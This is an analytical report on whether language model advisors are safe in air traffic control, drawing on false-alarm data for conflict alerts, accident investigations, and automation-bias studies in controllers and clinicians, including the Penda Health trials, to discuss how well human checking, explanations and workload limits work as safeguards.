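This is good evidence that controllers don't routinely stop responding when around half of alerts are false. It is only weak evidence about a tool with 90% false alarms, and a comparison of five centers could easily miss a modest effect. The sample also had only about 270 true alerts. If controllers ignored one true alert in every 1,000 because of earlier false alarms, a sample this size would have roughly a three-in-four chance of containing no such case.

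Allendoerfer and colleagues instead measured whether controllers needed the alerts, by comparing 607 conflict alerts with recordings of controllers' radio calls. En route controllers gave no response to 62% of the alerts. Across all facilities, 67% of the responses that controllers did make came before the alert. The researchers estimate that as many as 87% of en route conflict alerts were unnecessary, which matches the 62% plus two-thirds of the remaining 38%. Their estimate for approach controllers and towers was 81%.

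The figures of 45% and 87% are compatible because a conflict alert can be true but unnecessary, for example when a controller has already told an aircraft to turn but the turn has not yet shown up on radar. An evaluation of an advisor should report both the share of alerts that are false and the share that are unnecessary, because controllers have to spend time on both.

Controllers who first responded after a conflict alert took a median of 78 seconds to tell a pilot about the other aircraft and 88 seconds to give an instruction. They seem to have treated most alerts as a reason to watch the aircraft. An advisor that immediately recommended a turn would often do so well before the controller thought action was necessary.

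A much more extreme case comes from West Africa. In Diack, Blundell and Li (2024), *The Impacts of Systematic False Alarms on Air Traffic Controllers' Situation Awareness*, three experienced controllers reviewed all 315 short-term conflict alerts that one system gave in 11 months and judged 313 to be false. That is 99.4%, though the abstract gives 99.9%.

In 229 cases, the system displayed one aircraft twice because its radar position didn't match the position it broadcast, then warned of a conflict between the two. Another 29 alerts involved no real aircraft at the displayed positions. Fixing these two faults would remove 258 false alerts without raising the threshold, but 55 of the remaining 57 alerts would be false.

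Of 26 controllers who answered a survey, 73% said the false alerts increased their workload and 27% said they suppressed the alerts. No incident occurred during the period, but this is only slightly reassuring because there were just two true alerts to miss and controllers had other, more accurate warnings.

### What accident investigators found

The NTSB's 2006 recommendations followed 11 accidents. In ten, an aircraft flew into the ground or an obstacle, and the other was a mid-air collision. In several of the accidents, the software gave a timely warning but the controllers didn't act on it. When investigators asked why, controllers repeatedly mentioned how many unnecessary alarms they heard.

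One of these cases happened on Guam in December 2002, when an Airbus A330 descended too early while approaching the airport. A low-altitude warning stayed on the approach controller's screen for 75 seconds. She heard the accompanying alarm but didn't contact the crew or the tower, because she wrongly expected a second alarm if the danger continued. She also told investigators that such alerts "go off all the time". The aircraft hit power lines, and a cockpit warning led the crew to climb away about 30 feet above houses and the ground.

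In February 2006, a conflict alert was on display for about 40 seconds before two small aircraft collided near San Diego, killing all three people on board. The three controllers who should have noticed the alert said they had not seen or heard it.

The NTSB recommended that the FAA redesign both kinds of alert to attract attention reliably, and that it eliminate unwarranted low-altitude alerts. It warned that making alarms more noticeable would not work unless the FAA also reduced false alarms. One predictable response to a louder alarm is to tape over the loudspeaker. Allendoerfer and colleagues report that someone at an FAA facility taped over one in the 1990s.

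Investigations can't establish how often false alarms cause a missed response, because investigators study only cases that ended badly and controllers who missed an alert have a reason to blame the alarm. But the investigations show that a controller can overlook a true alert on an otherwise normal shift, a possibility the 2009 study was too small to rule out.

The collision between an Army helicopter and a passenger jet at Washington in January 2025 is harder to interpret. AeroXplorer's *100% Preventable* reports that a conflict alert appeared when the aircraft were 1.6 miles apart. The controller told the helicopter to pass behind the jet but didn't issue a formal safety alert. The tower had received nearly half a dozen conflict alerts that evening, according to the Washington Times (2026), and the earlier ones may have made this one seem routine. But the controller was also working two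 positions at once, the NTSB found, and local practice relied on helicopter pilots to keep other aircraft in sight. The board's 32 recommendations to the FAA included changes to conflict alerts, AVweb reported.

### Laboratory evidence

Researchers separate compliance, which means acting when an alert appears, from reliance, which means assuming all is well when there is no alert. Ruskin, Corvin and Rice (2021), in *A Handbook for Effective Signaling in Air Traffic Control*, explain that later experiments found false alarms and misses can each reduce both, although early ones had linked false alarms to lower compliance and misses to lower reliance. In other experiments, people who saw one aid make mistakes began to distrust the others, even when those worked perfectly. A poor language model advisor could therefore weaken controllers' response to the ordinary conflict alert beside it.

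Wickens and Colcombe tested the effect of lowering the alert threshold in *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting Associated With a Cockpit Display* (2007). In each of two experiments, 12 student pilots used a joystick to keep a cursor on target while watching a small traffic display for conflicts. For every 80 aircraft, the basic alert made 10 misses and 10 false alarms in the first experiment and 4 misses and 16 false alarms in the second, so its overall accuracy was the same.

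With more false alarms, pilots responded about a second more slowly in some conditions, including when the joystick task was easy. But they were much better at telling conflicts from safe traffic. Their joystick error also fell by about 10%, perhaps because they could watch the traffic display less closely. Wickens and Colcombe could not fully explain the improvement in detection, and the experiments used different pilots.

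Wickens and Colcombe report that false alarms reduced compliance, but the evidence for this is mixed. Pilots with the basic alert complied more with correct alerts in the experiment with more false alarms, where about 70% of alerts were true. Wickens and Colcombe warn against assuming the same benefits when hazards are so rare that well under half of alerts are true.

Hospital staff can end up responding to few alarms when alarms are frequent and unreliable. Allendoerfer and colleagues cite one study in which alarms sounded as often as every 4.5 minutes in operating rooms, with up to 75% of them false or unnecessary. In another, anaesthetists responded to only 3.4% of alarms. Ignoring an unnecessary alarm can be the right decision, so the 3.4% figure doesn't measure how many true alarms they missed.

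### The 70% threshold

Papers on automation often cite a reliability of about 70% as the level below which people would do better without an automated aid. The figure comes from a 2007 review by Wickens and Dixon, which scored 35 comparisons between people working with and without an imperfect aid. A line fitted to the scores crossed from harm to benefit at a reliability of 70%, with a 95% confidence interval from 63% to 77%.

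Rein, Masalonis and colleagues (2012), in *Separation Management*, repeated the analysis for the FAA, selecting studies more strictly and measuring the size of each effect. They estimated the crossing point at 0.65, with an interval from 0.39 to 0.72. Only two of their 12 studies found any harm, and both came from the same research group. Without those two, there would have been no crossing point to estimate. Only one of the 12 studied air traffic control, and many of the participants were students, who have more room to improve than experienced controllers.

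A bigger problem is that reliability is the share of all situations that a tool handles correctly, including the safe ones in which it gives no alert. The tool in the first example has a reliability of 99%, although only 9% of its alerts are true, and a tool that never gave an alert would score 99.9%.

Rein and colleagues found the same problem in the FAA's Conflict Probe, which predicts conflicts up to 20 minutes ahead. In tests with traffic from Washington's en route center, its best reliability was 0.96 when they counted every safe encounter without an alert as a success, and 0.19 when they counted none. The test engineers defined an encounter as any two aircraft coming within 25 miles and 4,000 feet of each other, although pairs near those limits would not generally concern a controller. The tool's reliability is therefore far above or below the 70% threshold, depending on which safe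 encounters count.

The share of true alerts avoids this ambiguity. For the Washington traffic, engineers adjusted the software to raise this share from about 10% to 20%, which cut the number of false alarms per true alert from nine to four. But Rein and colleagues found no reliable relationship between the share of true alerts and how much an aid helped people, so they could not use it to derive a new threshold.

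Allendoerfer and colleagues estimate that over 80% of alerts were unnecessary and compare this with the 70% threshold, but the two numbers measure different things. For the same reason, an authority should disregard a claim that an advisor is "more than 70% reliable" unless the applicant explains which situations were counted.

### Why controllers may tolerate less from written advice

A controller can usually dismiss a false conflict alert quickly. If the same aircraft appears twice on the screen, or two aircraft are clearly at different heights, a glance may be enough. In the illustrative timeline for a 90-second warning, the controller took 20 seconds to read the aircraft's heights, headings and speeds and check a possible turn. If 9% of alerts are true, there are about ten false ones for each true one. The controller then spends about 20 seconds on false alarms for every real conflict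 if each takes two seconds to check, but more than three minutes if each takes 20, and will be tempted to stop checking.

The 2009 field study also doesn't show whether controllers trusted the alerts, because many had already noticed the conflict and would have acted anyway. An advisor is most useful when the controller hasn't noticed the conflict, which is also when a history of false alarms could do the most harm.

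Controllers can ignore an unnecessary alert without affecting the traffic, but following an unnecessary instruction to turn changes an aircraft's path and may create a conflict with another aircraft. *Benefits of Imperfect Conflict Resolution Advisory Aids for Future Air Traffic Control* says it is unknown how far the findings on conflict alerts apply to systems that also recommend a solution. Until someone measures how controllers respond to a language model's advice over many shifts, the cautious assumption is that the findings apply to it only in part.

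### Graded alerts

False alarms can do less harm if alerts about doubtful or distant hazards are less intrusive. Allendoerfer and colleagues propose three levels of conflict alert based on urgency, ranging from a small, slowly flashing label to rapid flashing of the aircraft's whole data label with a high-pitched tone. They also suggest that an alert dismissed by a controller should return if the situation gets worse, for example when the predicted loss of separation is 45 seconds away instead of 75. An advisor could treat dismissed advice the same way.

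The levels could also show how likely a conflict is. Ruskin and colleagues suggest that displaying the automation's confidence may improve controllers' trust, but the experimental support is uneven. Wickens and Colcombe tested a three-level alert that marked borderline cases in amber or with the spoken words "traffic traffic". It did not generally improve detection, and in the first experiment it made joystick control slightly worse. In *Benchmarking Automation-Aided Signal Detection*, a fairly accurate aid gave participants its judgement and showed how certain it was, but they still used it poorly. They worked less efficiently with the aid than pairs of people did with each other.

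A language model's stated confidence can also mislead operators if conflicts are rarer in real traffic than in the test set. Suppose half of the aircraft pairs in a test set are in conflict, and the advisor is right nine times in ten when it reports a 90% chance of conflict. If only one pair in 1,000 were in conflict and nothing else changed, the same report would be right less than 1% of the time. Developers would have to correct the percentages for real traffic and check them there. Grading an advisor's output by urgency is safer, because conventional software can calculate the time and distance to the predicted loss of separation.

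### Counting false alarms in free-form advice

To judge a conflict alert, assessors only have to decide whether there was a conflict. Advice can fail in more ways, and each needs a different remedy.

| Fault | Definition | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Unneeded | The aircraft would have stayed far enough apart without the advice, or the controller had already solved the problem | "Turn left" for an aircraft that the controller has just told to turn |
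| Wrong | There is a real conflict, but following the advice would leave the aircraft too close or create another conflict | A climb into the path of a third aircraft |
| Late | The advice would have worked earlier, but there is no longer time to check it, give the instruction and complete the manoeuvre | A suitable turn that appears 20 seconds before the aircraft meet |
| Unusable | The controller can't turn the advice into an instruction in the time available | "Consider a change of level", with no callsign or height |

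Assessors can identify most of these faults by replaying recorded traffic in a simulator with and without the advice. The run with advice should include realistic delays for the controller and pilot. Recordings of the controller's instructions would show whether the controller had already dealt with the conflict. Working controllers would have to judge whether the wording was usable.

If the minimum separation is 5 miles and two aircraft would have passed 5.1 miles apart, most controllers would be glad of a warning, even though it is technically a false alarm. The engineers who tested the Conflict Probe also tried a scoring method that gave partial credit for alerts like this, and the best share of true alerts for the Washington traffic rose from 20% to 35%. An applicant could report both figures but should set the rules for partial credit before the test.

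Suppose an advisor makes 200 suggestions in a trial and 100 of them concern real conflicts. By the usual definition, its positive predictive value is 50%. If 10 of those 100 are wrong, another 20 are late and another 10 are unusable, only 60 of the 200 suggestions, or 30%, would have helped. When a suggestion has several faults, such as being both wrong and late, assessors should record each fault but count the suggestion only once in the total of unhelpful suggestions.

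The number of suggestions per hour matters as much as the share that help. The West African system gave less than one conflict alert a day, so its controllers rarely had to deal with a false one. If an advisor made 20 suggestions an hour and 70% didn't help, a controller who spent 20 seconds on each of the 14 unhelpful ones would lose almost five minutes an hour.

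## Do operators catch wrong advice?

Operators catch some wrong advice. In recent experiments and clinic records, doctors followed between about a quarter and four-fifths of the wrong advice that software gave them, depending on the format of the advice and the difficulty of the case. Most of this evidence comes from tasks that allowed minutes for a decision, and controllers with only seconds could do worse. If a developer argues that an advisor is safe because a human makes the decision, someone has to measure how often operators catch its wrong advice.

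### What a human check is worth

If an advisor gives dangerously wrong advice once in 1,000 cases and controllers miss 30% of those errors, three errors get through in every 10,000 cases. Without the controllers, ten would, so their check makes the advice about three times safer. That is a small gain by aviation standards, because the acceptable failure rates for the top levels of aircraft software differ by a factor of 100 from one level to the next. To justify moving the advisor down one level, controllers would have to miss no more than one dangerous error in 100.

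The 30% is also an average over very different errors. In this invented example, most errors are easy to spot, but most of those that get through are not:

| Kind of error | Errors per million cases | Share that controllers miss | Errors that get through |
|---|---|---|---|
| Obvious, such as a turn straight towards a nearby aircraft | 750 | 10% | 75 |
| Subtle, such as a turn that creates a new conflict four minutes later | 250 | 90% | 225 |
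| All errors | 1,000 | 30% | 300 |

If the developers then eliminate every obvious error, the advisor is wrong only a quarter as often, but operators still miss 225 errors. An applicant who applied the old 30% miss rate to the remaining errors would predict 75. A miss rate therefore applies only to the version of the advisor and the mix of errors tested.

A less watchful controller can undo only so much of a better model's benefit, because at worst the controller misses every error. If a better model made only 100 dangerous errors per million cases, fewer would get through than in the table even if nobody checked its advice. Reducing the advisor's errors is a more dependable way to improve safety than asking people to be more careful.

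### Following wrong advice and trusting silence

Automation bias causes two kinds of mistake. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) summarises the usual distinction: people make errors of commission when they follow incorrect advice, and errors of omission when they miss a problem that the aid did not flag. Errors of commission are failures of compliance, and errors of omission are failures of reliance. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that both have occurred in aviation and in monitoring tasks. Testing whether controllers reject bad suggestions measures only errors of commission.

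*Automation in Future Air Traffic Management* (Metzger and Parasuraman, 2005) tested fully qualified controllers with a conflict-detection aid. The simulated traffic followed the "Free Flight" concept, in which pilots share responsibility for decisions with controllers. In the first experiment, a reliable aid improved the controllers' performance and reduced their mental workload. In the second, the aid was inaccurate, and controllers detected one particular conflict better without it. This shows that an inaccurate aid can make even experienced controllers worse at detecting a conflict, but a result for one conflict can't establish how often that happens.

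*Effects of Imperfect Automation Support on Air Traffic Controller Performance* (Rovira and Parasuraman, 2007) also found that controllers detected conflicts better and sooner with reliable automation, and that their performance fell significantly when the automation was imperfect. Automation that missed conflicts harmed performance more than automation that raised false alarms, though this was only a marginal trend. Controllers felt more confident of managing without the aid when it was imperfect than when it was reliable, so they seem to have noticed its faults even though their performance still fell.

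An advisor that never gives a wrong instruction can still cause controllers to overlook more conflicts if it fails to report some and they become less watchful. Suppose controllers working alone overlook one conflict in 1,000, and the advisor gives no advice for 2% of conflicts. Suppose also that controllers handle every conflict it does report. If they remain as watchful as before, they will overlook only two conflicts in 100,000. But if they come to depend on the advisor and overlook 10% of the conflicts it misses, they will overlook two in 1,000 (0.02 × 0.1), twice as many as without it.

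### Errors that people and models share

A human check works best if people and the model find different cases difficult. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro, 2026) provides unusually direct evidence on whether they do. Thirteen Spanish family doctors held 260 spoken consultations with simulated patients whose conditions were hard to diagnose. An assistant built on GPT-4o listened and suggested diagnoses throughout. The researchers randomly chose whether the doctor could see the suggestions, but recorded them either way.

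Overall, doctors who saw the suggestions included the correct diagnosis among their one to three final diagnoses in 75% of consultations, compared with 65% for doctors without help. When the assistant's main suggestion was wrong, doctors who could see it gave the same wrong diagnosis first in 29 of 51 consultations (57%), compared with 19 of 47 (40%) for doctors who couldn't. The doctors who couldn't see it had not copied the assistant, so the same features of the case must have misled them.

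The published counts also imply that unaided doctors put the right diagnosis first in about 64% of cases when the assistant's hidden suggestion was right, but about 30% when it was wrong. The cases were deliberately difficult, so the doctors' and the assistant's errors could overlap less in everyday practice. It would still be a mistake to assume that doctors are as accurate on the cases the assistant gets wrong as on other cases.

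After adjustment for differences between doctors and cases, seeing the wrong suggestion raised agreement with it by 17 percentage points (95% confidence interval −3 to 37). The interval includes zero, so the experiment does not establish whether the doctors trusted the assistant too much. For a safety case, the 57% agreement rate matters more than the difference, because the doctor's check also misses errors that the doctor would have made without the assistant.

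A controller and a language model could make the same error because both start from the same false information, for example when the radar picture omits an aircraft or a pilot reads back one height and flies to another. A test that plants random mistakes in good advice would miss this problem. The planted mistakes should include real errors by the model, shown in the traffic that caused them.

Personalised advice could increase the overlap. *Strategic Conformance*, a 2017 thesis by Westin, explored whether air traffic controllers more readily accept advice that matches their own way of solving conflicts between aircraft. A later European project, MAHALO, built a machine-learning system to detect and resolve en-route conflicts. According to CORDIS's *Finding automation's place within air traffic control systems*, controllers were more open to systems that matched their preferred solutions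 and didn't add to their workload. They were less willing to accept every solution or to base decisions on the output without inspecting it first.

Controllers' wish to inspect the output is encouraging, but they may not do so during a busy shift. How often they accept advice is also a poor measure of its safety. If a controller habitually turns aircraft behind crossing traffic, an advisor trained to recommend the same turn will seem sensible even when the turn is a mistake. A familiar style may save time when the advice is right, so developers of such a system should measure acceptance of good and bad advice separately.

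### Past success and time pressure

*Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment in which Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate how suspicious 50 mammograms looked and showed them a suggested rating for each. The radiologists believed that the suggestions came from a new AI product, but the researchers had chosen them. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to establish the product's credibility. Of the next 40, 12 were wrong.

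| Radiologists' experience | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 80% | 20% |
| Moderate | 81% | 25% |
| Very experienced | 82% | 46% |

Experience helped, but even the best group was wrong more often than right when the suggestion was wrong. The experiment can't isolate the effect of the ten good suggestions, because no group started with bad ones.

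Rovira, McGarry and Parasuraman (2007) varied the reliability of aids that 18 people used to choose targets in a simulated military task. When an aid was wrong, people lost more accuracy if it recommended a decision than if it only organised the information, but only at the higher of two reliability levels. At the lower level, both types did harm. An advisory may therefore need stronger protection against errors than an alert does, particularly when the advisory is usually right.

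A certified advisor would be wrong much less often than the advisors in these experiments. Almost a third of the later mammogram suggestions were wrong, and the main diagnosis was wrong in 98 of the 260 simulated consultations. If an advisor is dangerously wrong once in 1,000 cases and a controller receives ten suggestions on each of 200 shifts a year, the controller will see about two dangerous errors a year among 2,000 suggestions. No short experiment can reproduce that experience, and a test with an error every few minutes would probably keep people more alert than real work does.

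Time pressure affects how operators check advice more directly. *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026) summarises a 2010 review in which Parasuraman and Manzey found that people are especially likely to skip independent verification when their mental workload is high. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* adds that people defer more to software as its output becomes harder to check. Both conditions apply to a conflict in a crowded sector, where the controller is busy and has to compare a proposed turn with more aircraft.

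Suppose controllers catch 90% of errors when they finish their check and 30% when they have to cut it short. If they finish two times out of three, they miss 30% of errors overall. If heavy traffic lets them finish only one time in three, they miss 50%, and uncaught errors rise from three cases in 10,000 to five, even though the advisor is as accurate as before.

Few of the experiments reproduce this kind of pressure. In the controller simulations, the traffic kept moving while people decided. The simulated consultations were live conversations of about six minutes, with no deadline measured in seconds. Doctors' miss rates are therefore useful as a warning to applicants, but they can't replace a measurement of controllers working under realistic time limits.

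### The Penda Health clinics

The largest body of evidence on language model advice in real work comes from Penda Health, a network of clinics in Nairobi. Clinical officers, who have three years of academic training and a one-year internship, see most patients. Penda's assistant, AI Consult, uses GPT-4o to comment on their notes.

In the first version, clinicians pressed a button to ask for comments. *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) reports on 1,469 of these consultations from July to September 2024, which trained physicians reviewed. The physicians judged the advice potentially harmful in 115 consultations (7.8%). Clinicians adopted that advice fully in 25 cases and partly in 42, a total of 67 (58%). Multiplying the two rates as before, potentially harmful advice reached the final notes in about 4.6% of consultations.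 Follow-up reviews found that no patient was hurt as a result.

Good advice reduced or removed a risk in 118 consultations, which the researchers put at 22% of those in which it could have helped. They conclude that clinicians were much more likely to act on harmful advice than on beneficial advice. But when they re-examined the cases with major safety concerns, they found that most involved omissions, such as the model endorsing a wrong treatment that the clinician had already written down. A clinician can follow that advice by doing nothing, whereas good advice usually requires a change of plan. The 58% therefore fairly measures how many errors got past both the model and the clinician, but it overstates how often the model's advice led clinicians into a mistake.

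Even the number of harmful suggestions depends on who counts them. Penda's own team had audited 100 earlier cases and found no unsafe advice. If the true rate had been 7.8%, the chance of finding none would have been about one in 3,000. The tool may have changed between the two reviews, but the reviewers more likely had different standards. An approval test needs a written definition of harmful advice before the review starts.

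The second version of AI Consult checked notes automatically and showed a green, yellow or red signal. Clinicians had to open and acknowledge a red alert, but could then keep their original plan. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) compared clinicians chosen at random to have the tool with colleagues who didn't have it. The abstract reports 39,849 visits, but the two groups add up to 39,579. Physicians who didn't know which clinicians had the tool rated a sample of 5,666 visits and found 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors in the group that had it.

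This is a substantial benefit, but there are some reasons for caution. OpenAI, which makes GPT-4o, funded the study and took part in the analysis. The physicians judged care from the written notes, which the tool was designed to improve. Pairs of physicians agreed only moderately on whether a visit contained an error.

The benefit in the study depended heavily on getting clinicians to respond to the alerts. Some clinicians had the tool, while for the others it ran in shadow mode, recording its output without displaying it. At first, 35% to 40% of visits in both groups ended with a red alert unresolved. Penda then made the tool faster, coached clinicians individually and showed them how they compared with their peers. The share fell to 20% among clinicians with the tool and stayed at 40% among the others. During the first month, before the coaching, the reductions in diagnostic and treatment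 errors were too small to distinguish from chance.

This kind of coaching could backfire if the advisor is often wrong. Penda measured success by how many red alerts clinicians resolved, so a clinician could score well by obeying every one. Penda reviewed the red alerts and found them generally good, which justified the target. An air traffic organisation that sets a similar target should also measure how often controllers reject bad advice.

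Physicians found a treatment error in 34% of visits that ended with a green signal for treatment, compared with 68% after a red signal. Green therefore meant that an error was less likely, but a clinician who took it to mean "no errors" would often have been wrong. Penda had added the green tick because, without it, clinicians waited in case an alert was still coming. Controllers would also need to know when an air traffic advisor had finished checking. A label such as "no conflict found in the next five minutes" is safer than a tick because it shows what the software checked.

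Timing mattered in the clinics too. When Penda tried checking the notes only as the patient left for the pharmacy or laboratory, clinicians had often already explained the plan and were uncomfortable changing it. The tool also slowed down in real use because many clinics sent requests at once, but engineers eventually cut the average response time to less than three seconds. Penda preferred GPT-4o to slower reasoning models because better advice was of little use if it came after the decision.

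*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial of the second version, with 103 clinical officers and 9,691 patients. Treatment failed within 14 days for 2.2% of patients whose clinicians had the tool and 2.0% of the others. After adjustment for differences between clinicians and clinics, the odds of failure were 23% lower with the tool, but the confidence interval ran from 45% lower to 8% higher. The researchers had planned the trial to detect a halving of failures, so it could easily have missed a modest benefit. The tool improved the diagnoses and treatment plans recorded in the notes.

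The trial also included an expert review of 1,000 red alerts. The experts rated 918 of them mostly or definitely safe and appropriate, and 42 unsafe or inappropriate to some degree. Clinicians followed the advice fully in 195 cases, partly in 573 and not at all in 232. The experts considered the clinician's response unjustified in 716 cases, and the most common mistake was failing to act fully on a good alert. At least 634 of the 716 cases must have involved good alerts, because only 82 alerts were rated neutral or worse.

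The clinicians clearly didn't obey automatically, but this doesn't show a regulator that the human check works, because a person who often ignores good advice doesn't necessarily recognise bad advice. The 42 poor alerts would also be too few to measure the catch rate precisely. If clinicians had rejected half of them, the margin of error would be about 15 percentage points either way. The clinicians didn't have to respond in seconds either, since the median consultation lasted 11 minutes.

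### Do explanations help people find the error?

An explanation can reveal a mistake, such as a fact that contradicts the radar picture. It can also make wrong advice more convincing. *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026) reports both effects in a study of 46 physicians, who answered questions first alone and then with a language model. Their accuracy rose from 71% to 83%. When they had been right and the model was wrong, they gave up their correct answer 35% of the time. This is close to the 30% in the opening example, but the confidence interval runs from about 22% to 49%.

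The average hides a large difference between answers with and without a supporting citation:

| | Without a citation | With a citation |
|---|---|---|
| Physicians who were wrong adopted the model's correct answer | 34% | 77% |
| Physicians who were right gave in to the model's wrong answer | 8% | 65% |

Citations made the physicians more willing to follow the model whether or not it was right. The answers with and without citations may have differed in other ways, so the citations may not explain the whole difference. If the same rates applied to an advisor that is dangerously wrong once in 1,000 cases, operators would miss 0.8 dangerous errors per 10,000 cases without citations and 6.5 with them.

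The format of an explanation also matters. *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues, 2026) tested 101 American radiologists on 20 cases each. One group worked alone, and the other three received GPT-4's advice in different formats. The reading times below assume 240 words a minute.

| Format | Average length | Reading time | Change in accuracy compared with no advice | Wrong advice followed |
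|---|---|---|---|---|
| A diagnosis with little or no explanation | 63 words | 16 seconds | +5 points (could be chance) | 25–31% |
| Five possible diagnoses with short reasons | 209 words | 52 seconds | +2.5 points (could be chance) | 63–80% |
| One diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning | 189 words | 47 seconds | +12 points | 30% |

Spitzer and colleagues conclude that step-by-step reasoning helps physicians notice errors. Radiologists did reject wrong advice more often with it than with the list of five diagnoses, but about as often as with a bare diagnosis. Part of the advantage came from more accurate advice, since GPT-4 was right in 80% of cases when it reasoned step by step and 75% when it gave a bare diagnosis. When the researchers kept only the cases in which GPT-4 was consistently right or consistently wrong across formats, they found no significant advantage. Each format also included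 only four to seven wrong diagnoses, so one unusual case could change the percentages considerably.

The result for lists is a reason not to offer controllers several options. Spitzer and colleagues suggest that a list of five seems complete, so people stop looking for a sixth. A list of three headings could likewise keep a controller from considering a simple change of altitude.

The radiologists could take as long as they wanted. In the illustrative timeline for a 90-second conflict warning, the controller had 20 seconds for advice, enough to read only the shortest format. Any benefit from 189 words of reasoning therefore doesn't apply there, though it might apply to advice given ten minutes ahead.

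Other studies give little reason to rely on explanations as a safeguard. *AI Consilium* (2026) describes a randomised experiment in which Jabbour and colleagues gave clinicians systematically biased AI recommendations. The clinicians' accuracy fell, and visual explanations did not eliminate the effect. *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases* reports that biased answers removed much of the benefit that less experienced physicians otherwise gained from the model, and that adding the model's reasoning did not restore it.

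A more useful test of an explanation is whether it makes checking the advice easier than solving the original problem. Research summarised in *Trusting the Tool* found that explanations that do this reduce over-reliance. A calculated result such as "with this turn, 6 miles apart" passes the test because it gives the controller something to measure, but a paragraph about why a left turn suits the traffic flow does not.

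### Deciding first and knowing the limits

Another way to reduce over-reliance is to have people decide before they see the advice, which researchers call cognitive forcing. In the 90-second timeline, the controller has read the traffic and checked a possible turn by second 25. Even if the advisor has an answer in two seconds, showing it only at second 25 might be safer, because the controller would already have a plan to compare it with.

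Giving advice only after operators have formed a view may protect them from bad advice, but it also makes good advice less useful. Spitzer and colleagues cite research on diagnosis in which suggestions improved accuracy when physicians saw them before forming a view, but had little benefit afterwards. Because waiting also uses up the time budget, developers should test both timings and count how often controllers reject good advice as well as how often they accept bad advice.

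Operators need calibrated trust, meaning trust that matches the advisor's actual reliability. An overall accuracy figure isn't enough, because reliability can vary with the type of advice. The model in the *ChatATC* experiment was much more reliable with altitude changes than with turns, so a controller who trusted all of its advice equally would trust the altitude changes too little, the turns too much, or both.

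The German Aerospace Center (DLR) studied how to build this kind of trust in its four-year LOKI project. Researchers developed an assistant that helps pilots choose another route or airport when time is short, and investigated what information pilots need in order to understand and judge its recommendations. According to DLR's *AI opens up new possibilities for air traffic control and the cockpit* (2026), for aviation staff to trust an AI, they need clear information about what it can and can't do, suitable training, and gradual introduction of new functions, as well as good performance from the AI.

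DLR's announcement includes no figures for how often pilots caught a bad recommendation, so it doesn't show that trust based on these conditions would be well placed. Their practical advantage is that most of the work happens before an emergency. A pilot who has learned in a simulator that the assistant doesn't account for closed runways can check for one immediately, without having to read an explanation during the emergency.

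## How does advice change workload and skill over time?

An advisor can make a controller's work easier on average but harder in the most difficult few minutes. Over months, it may also weaken the skills the controller needs when the advisor fails, although the evidence for this skill loss is mixed and comes mostly from pilots and doctors. Both effects become more dangerous if an air traffic organisation uses the time saved to accept more aircraft.

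### Easier hours, harder minutes

Advice saves work when the controller can use it almost unchanged, and adds work when they have to read, check and reject it. Suppose a controller spends 45 seconds on each of 40 aircraft in an hour, six of them in the busiest five minutes. An advisor saves six seconds per aircraft by drafting routine instructions. But in the busiest five minutes, it also suggests three bad turns, and each takes 30 seconds to read, check and reject.

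| | Without the advisor | With the advisor |
|---|---|---|
| Work in the whole hour | 1,800 seconds (50% of the time) | 1,650 seconds (46%) |
| Work in the busiest five minutes | 270 seconds (90%) | 324 seconds (108%) |

The hourly average falls, but for five minutes the controller has more work than time and may skip checking the advice.

Workload also peaks when a controller has to take over from software. Giving instructions helps controllers keep a mental picture of where each aircraft is and what it will do next. People who mainly watch software do the work can lose that picture, which researchers call being out of the loop. If the software stops, they have to rebuild the picture while keeping the aircraft apart. The risk is smaller with an advisor that only makes suggestions, but a controller who accepts nearly all of them is not much more involved than one who mainly watches.

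Eurocontrol's Maastricht control centre, MUAC, is developing the ARGOS prototype. Its aims for automation include less routine work, more attention for complex problems and "less stress but more traffic". These aims partly conflict, because routine instructions help controllers stay familiar with the traffic, and extra aircraft use up the time that automation saves.

Earlier advice should cause fewer peaks in workload. ASTRA, a tool from the European research programme SESAR, predicts complex traffic up to an hour ahead and suggests changes of height, speed or direction. *Real-time validation of an AI-based solution for tactical air traffic complexity prediction* reports that its suggestions reduced controllers' workload in simulations. Controllers can check these suggestions before the traffic builds up, so the result is weak evidence about advice during a conflict.

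### How researchers measure workload

Researchers commonly measure workload with two questionnaires. People complete the NASA Task Load Index (NASA-TLX) after a session, rating mental demand, physical demand, time pressure, performance, effort and frustration. Instantaneous Self-Assessment (ISA) interrupts them every few minutes during the session for a single rating of how busy they are. A NASA-TLX score for a whole session can miss a short peak in workload, but ISA can catch it if a prompt arrives at the right moment. Slow answers to the prompts can also indicate high workload, because busy controllers put off responding.

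*The Impact of Single Controller Operation vs. Dual-Operator Setups on Workload* (Hunger and Materne, 2025) used both methods with 12 controllers at DLR. A European sector usually has two controllers, one who instructs the pilots and one who coordinates with neighbouring sectors. The participants worked in pairs and also alone with extra software support, at two traffic levels above 80% of the sector's maximum.

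Workload ratings did not differ significantly between the two arrangements, but controllers working alone took significantly longer to answer the ISA prompts. Hunger and Materne conclude that one controller per sector has substantial potential. The slower answers are a reason for more caution, since they suggest that these controllers had less attention to spare than their ratings indicated. With only 12 participants, the study could also have missed a moderate difference in the ratings.

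In earlier DLR simulations, one controller with assistance tools handled up to 80% of a sector's declared capacity, but the many new tools added to the controller's workload. DLR then developed a "digital controller" that can take over some of the tasks.

### DLR's 25% result

This digital controller is called DIRC (Digital Interactive Reliable Controller). In June 2026, DLR announced that in simulations, human controllers and DIRC together had managed up to 25% more traffic than a sector's current maximum. DLR's *AI-Driven Automation and Flexibility for Air Traffic Control* expresses the same result as 125% of declared capacity. It adds that European controllers took part and that DIRC is meant to let one controller run a sector. The figure probably comes from a validation study that Bruder (2024), the project's scientific lead, had scheduled for autumn 2025.

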